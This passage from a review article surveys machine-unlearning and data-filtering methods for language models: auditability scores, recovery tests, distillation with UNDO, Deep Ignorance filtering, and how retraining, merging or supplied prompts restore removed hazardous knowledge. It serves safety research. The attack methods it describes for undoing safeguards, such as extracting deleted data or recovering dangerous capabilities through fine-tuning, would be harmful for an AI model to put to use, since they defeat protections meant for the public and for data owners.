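The final system therefore still takes its answers from the original model, which was trained on the customer's data, and uses the unlearned model only as a detector. Retention improves so much because no unlearned model, not even CEU's badly damaged one, has to generate an answer. But the company has to keep running the original model to serve the version from which it has supposedly deleted her data. The arrangement resembles the domain certification of Emde and colleagues, but has no proved bound on what gets through.

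The auditability score can't distinguish removal from suppression either. Yang and Yeung's penalized model, which retains all the original's knowledge, would probably score very well, because the penalty makes the forgotten answers much less probable and leaves the others almost unchanged. GapWiden trains directly on the audited quantity, which makes a high score even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. The customer also has to trust the company's calculation, since she has neither model.

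Some of the published answers show how the filter can fail. To a question about whether a fictitious geologist holds a teaching position, the original model correctly answers that she is on the faculty at the University of Karachi, while the filtered system answers that she isn't tied to any educational institution. To a question about whether another author's books are used in education, the filtered system answers that they are, in different words from the correct answer. The forgetting score measures how many content words of the correct answer reappear, so a false statement and a reworded disclosure can both score well.

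On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, the procedure lowered the average retention score from 0.57 to 0.38 for news and from 0.42 to 0.40 for books. Tiwary and colleagues attribute these drops to overlap between the deleted and retained texts, which makes the filter reject legitimate answers.

The privacy scores also overstate the protection. An attack that does no better than chance counts as a perfect result, even if it is reliably wrong and the attacker could succeed by reversing her guesses. In a separate analysis that accounts for this, attackers could still achieve an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.65 against every method after the procedure, compared with 0.60 to 0.87 before it. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using their approach for models with public weights, because someone with the weights might exploit the widened gap to extract the data the customer wanted deleted.

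### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Recovery tests check for knowledge that a model's outputs don't reveal. In a simple version, a tester retrains the model on the forgotten facts, but if it then answers correctly, the retraining may have taught it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by dividing the unlearned facts into two groups, neither of which could be inferred from the other. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 200 people. Retraining it on 100 of them gives it no information about the other 100, so if it then gets those right as well, the information must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

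For facts learned in pre-training, this brought back 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods of the time had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts added in a later fine-tuning stage are easier to remove for good. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts this way could make unlearning look more durable than it is. In experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Rosati and colleagues, however, material learned late was harder to unlearn or quicker to return.

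A positive result from this design is strong evidence that knowledge remains, if the two groups are independent. A negative result is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different kind of retraining might have recovered it.

The design also works poorly for skills. Someone who practises half of the multiplication table may learn to multiply, so good results on the other half wouldn't show that they could already multiply before practising. To test for a skill, the tester needs a comparison model that never had it.

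### Identical answers, different recovery

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made that comparison with models small enough to retrain. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained its reference model on only the English.

They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. This is the best result that unlearning by adjusting outputs could achieve. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. They found the same with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

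A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. All three models had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in speed must come from the weights that the bilingual model kept from its original training. Even a perfect score in an output comparison like Yang and Yeung's would therefore not show how quickly a capability can return, as Rosati and colleagues' proof also implies.

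### Distillation into a partly reset model

The remedy this result suggests is to distill the model after ordinary unlearning, which means training a fresh network to copy its outputs. Those outputs express little of the unwanted capability, so the new network has little opportunity to acquire it.

Lee and colleagues distilled models after applying three unlearning methods, and the copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they came from. But a copy can only be as good as the model it learns from. In the arithmetic test, RMU left 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. Distillation after RMU still helped, but less.

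Training a completely new network is expensive, so the researchers also developed UNDO, which resets the unlearned model only partly. Each weight becomes

(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number,

where α sets how much of the old weight disappears and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. This damages the model, and distillation then repairs it until it regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until one pass through the pre-training data is complete.

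A larger α makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data did, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It saves more on labeling, since it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the data, while filtering requires a decision about every training document.

The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. The unlearned capabilities came back more slowly with UNDO than without it in every configuration they tried. But scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since the repair used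 only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training, compared with 20% to 35% in the small-model tests.

The clearest successes come from artificial settings, in which unwanted material such as Korean text made up half of the data and the retraining attacks lasted at most 500 steps. The researchers tried several learning rates and reported the worst outcome, which makes their comparisons fairer than a single attack would. But the experiments tested only some attacks, so they don't establish the minimum effort another attacker would need.

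### Filtering the data before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for some models and used unfiltered data for others.

The filtering pipeline first searches for words from a list compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two such words, more than 90% of the total, stay in the pre-training data. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts can then review the rest and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version skips this review and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

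The filtered models did about as well as chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge complete answers without seeing a list of options. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where general test-taking tricks may help. The researchers observed no loss of ability in other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with models treated by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's representations when the unwanted subject comes up. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing post-training methods. Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the models were trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models gained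 no hazardous knowledge from them.

| | Distillation into a partly reset model | Filtering before training |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 2 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Applies to an existing model | Yes | No |
| Compute | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | Full training, plus less than 1% for the filter |
| Longest retraining attack | 500 steps in the small-model tests | 10,000 steps |
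| Effect on other abilities | MMLU 4.88% lower for the real model | No loss observed |

The attack lengths aren't directly comparable because the models, subjects and training data differ. How long a filtered model resists also depends on the attack. Rosati and colleagues showed this by rescaling one of the Deep Ignorance models before retraining it.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining would not cost an attacker much, but suggest that obtaining good training data may be a greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000, even though they contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker might need expert help to collect the dangerous material itself. This gives some reason for optimism, but how much data an attack requires is still unknown.

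### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model may not have learned a hazardous fact in training, but it can still use that fact if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology, and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers by itself.

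Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with using hazardous information as well as recalling it. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

Filtering also works better for some targets than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as technical biology. It seems less suited to general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any specialized knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering has also failed to keep models from learning about some narrower scientific topics, and it was ineffective when tried on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The survey adds that companies often don't disclose how much data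 they filtered, which makes it hard to explain why results differ.

### Resistance to retraining in late 2026

Independent testers usually break protections much sooner than their developers do. Papers on new methods often report that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other groups, the best methods applied after training withstood only several hundred steps of harmful training, according to *Open Technical Problems*, whose evidence on this point dates from 2025 and earlier. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

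Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo the effects of current methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. In one case they cite, training on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough. They consider data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but recommend combining it with others because it works less well when someone supplies the model with the missing information.

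Tse and colleagues also warn that the usual evaluations can make protections look more durable than they are. A retraining attack that fails with one learning rate may succeed with another. Someone with the weights can also change the model in other ways, such as by merging it with another model, removing parts of it or storing it at lower precision. *Open Technical Problems* found no testing framework that covered all these changes. It also identified only one leading family of open-weight models, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying before release to restore dangerous capabilities by retraining.
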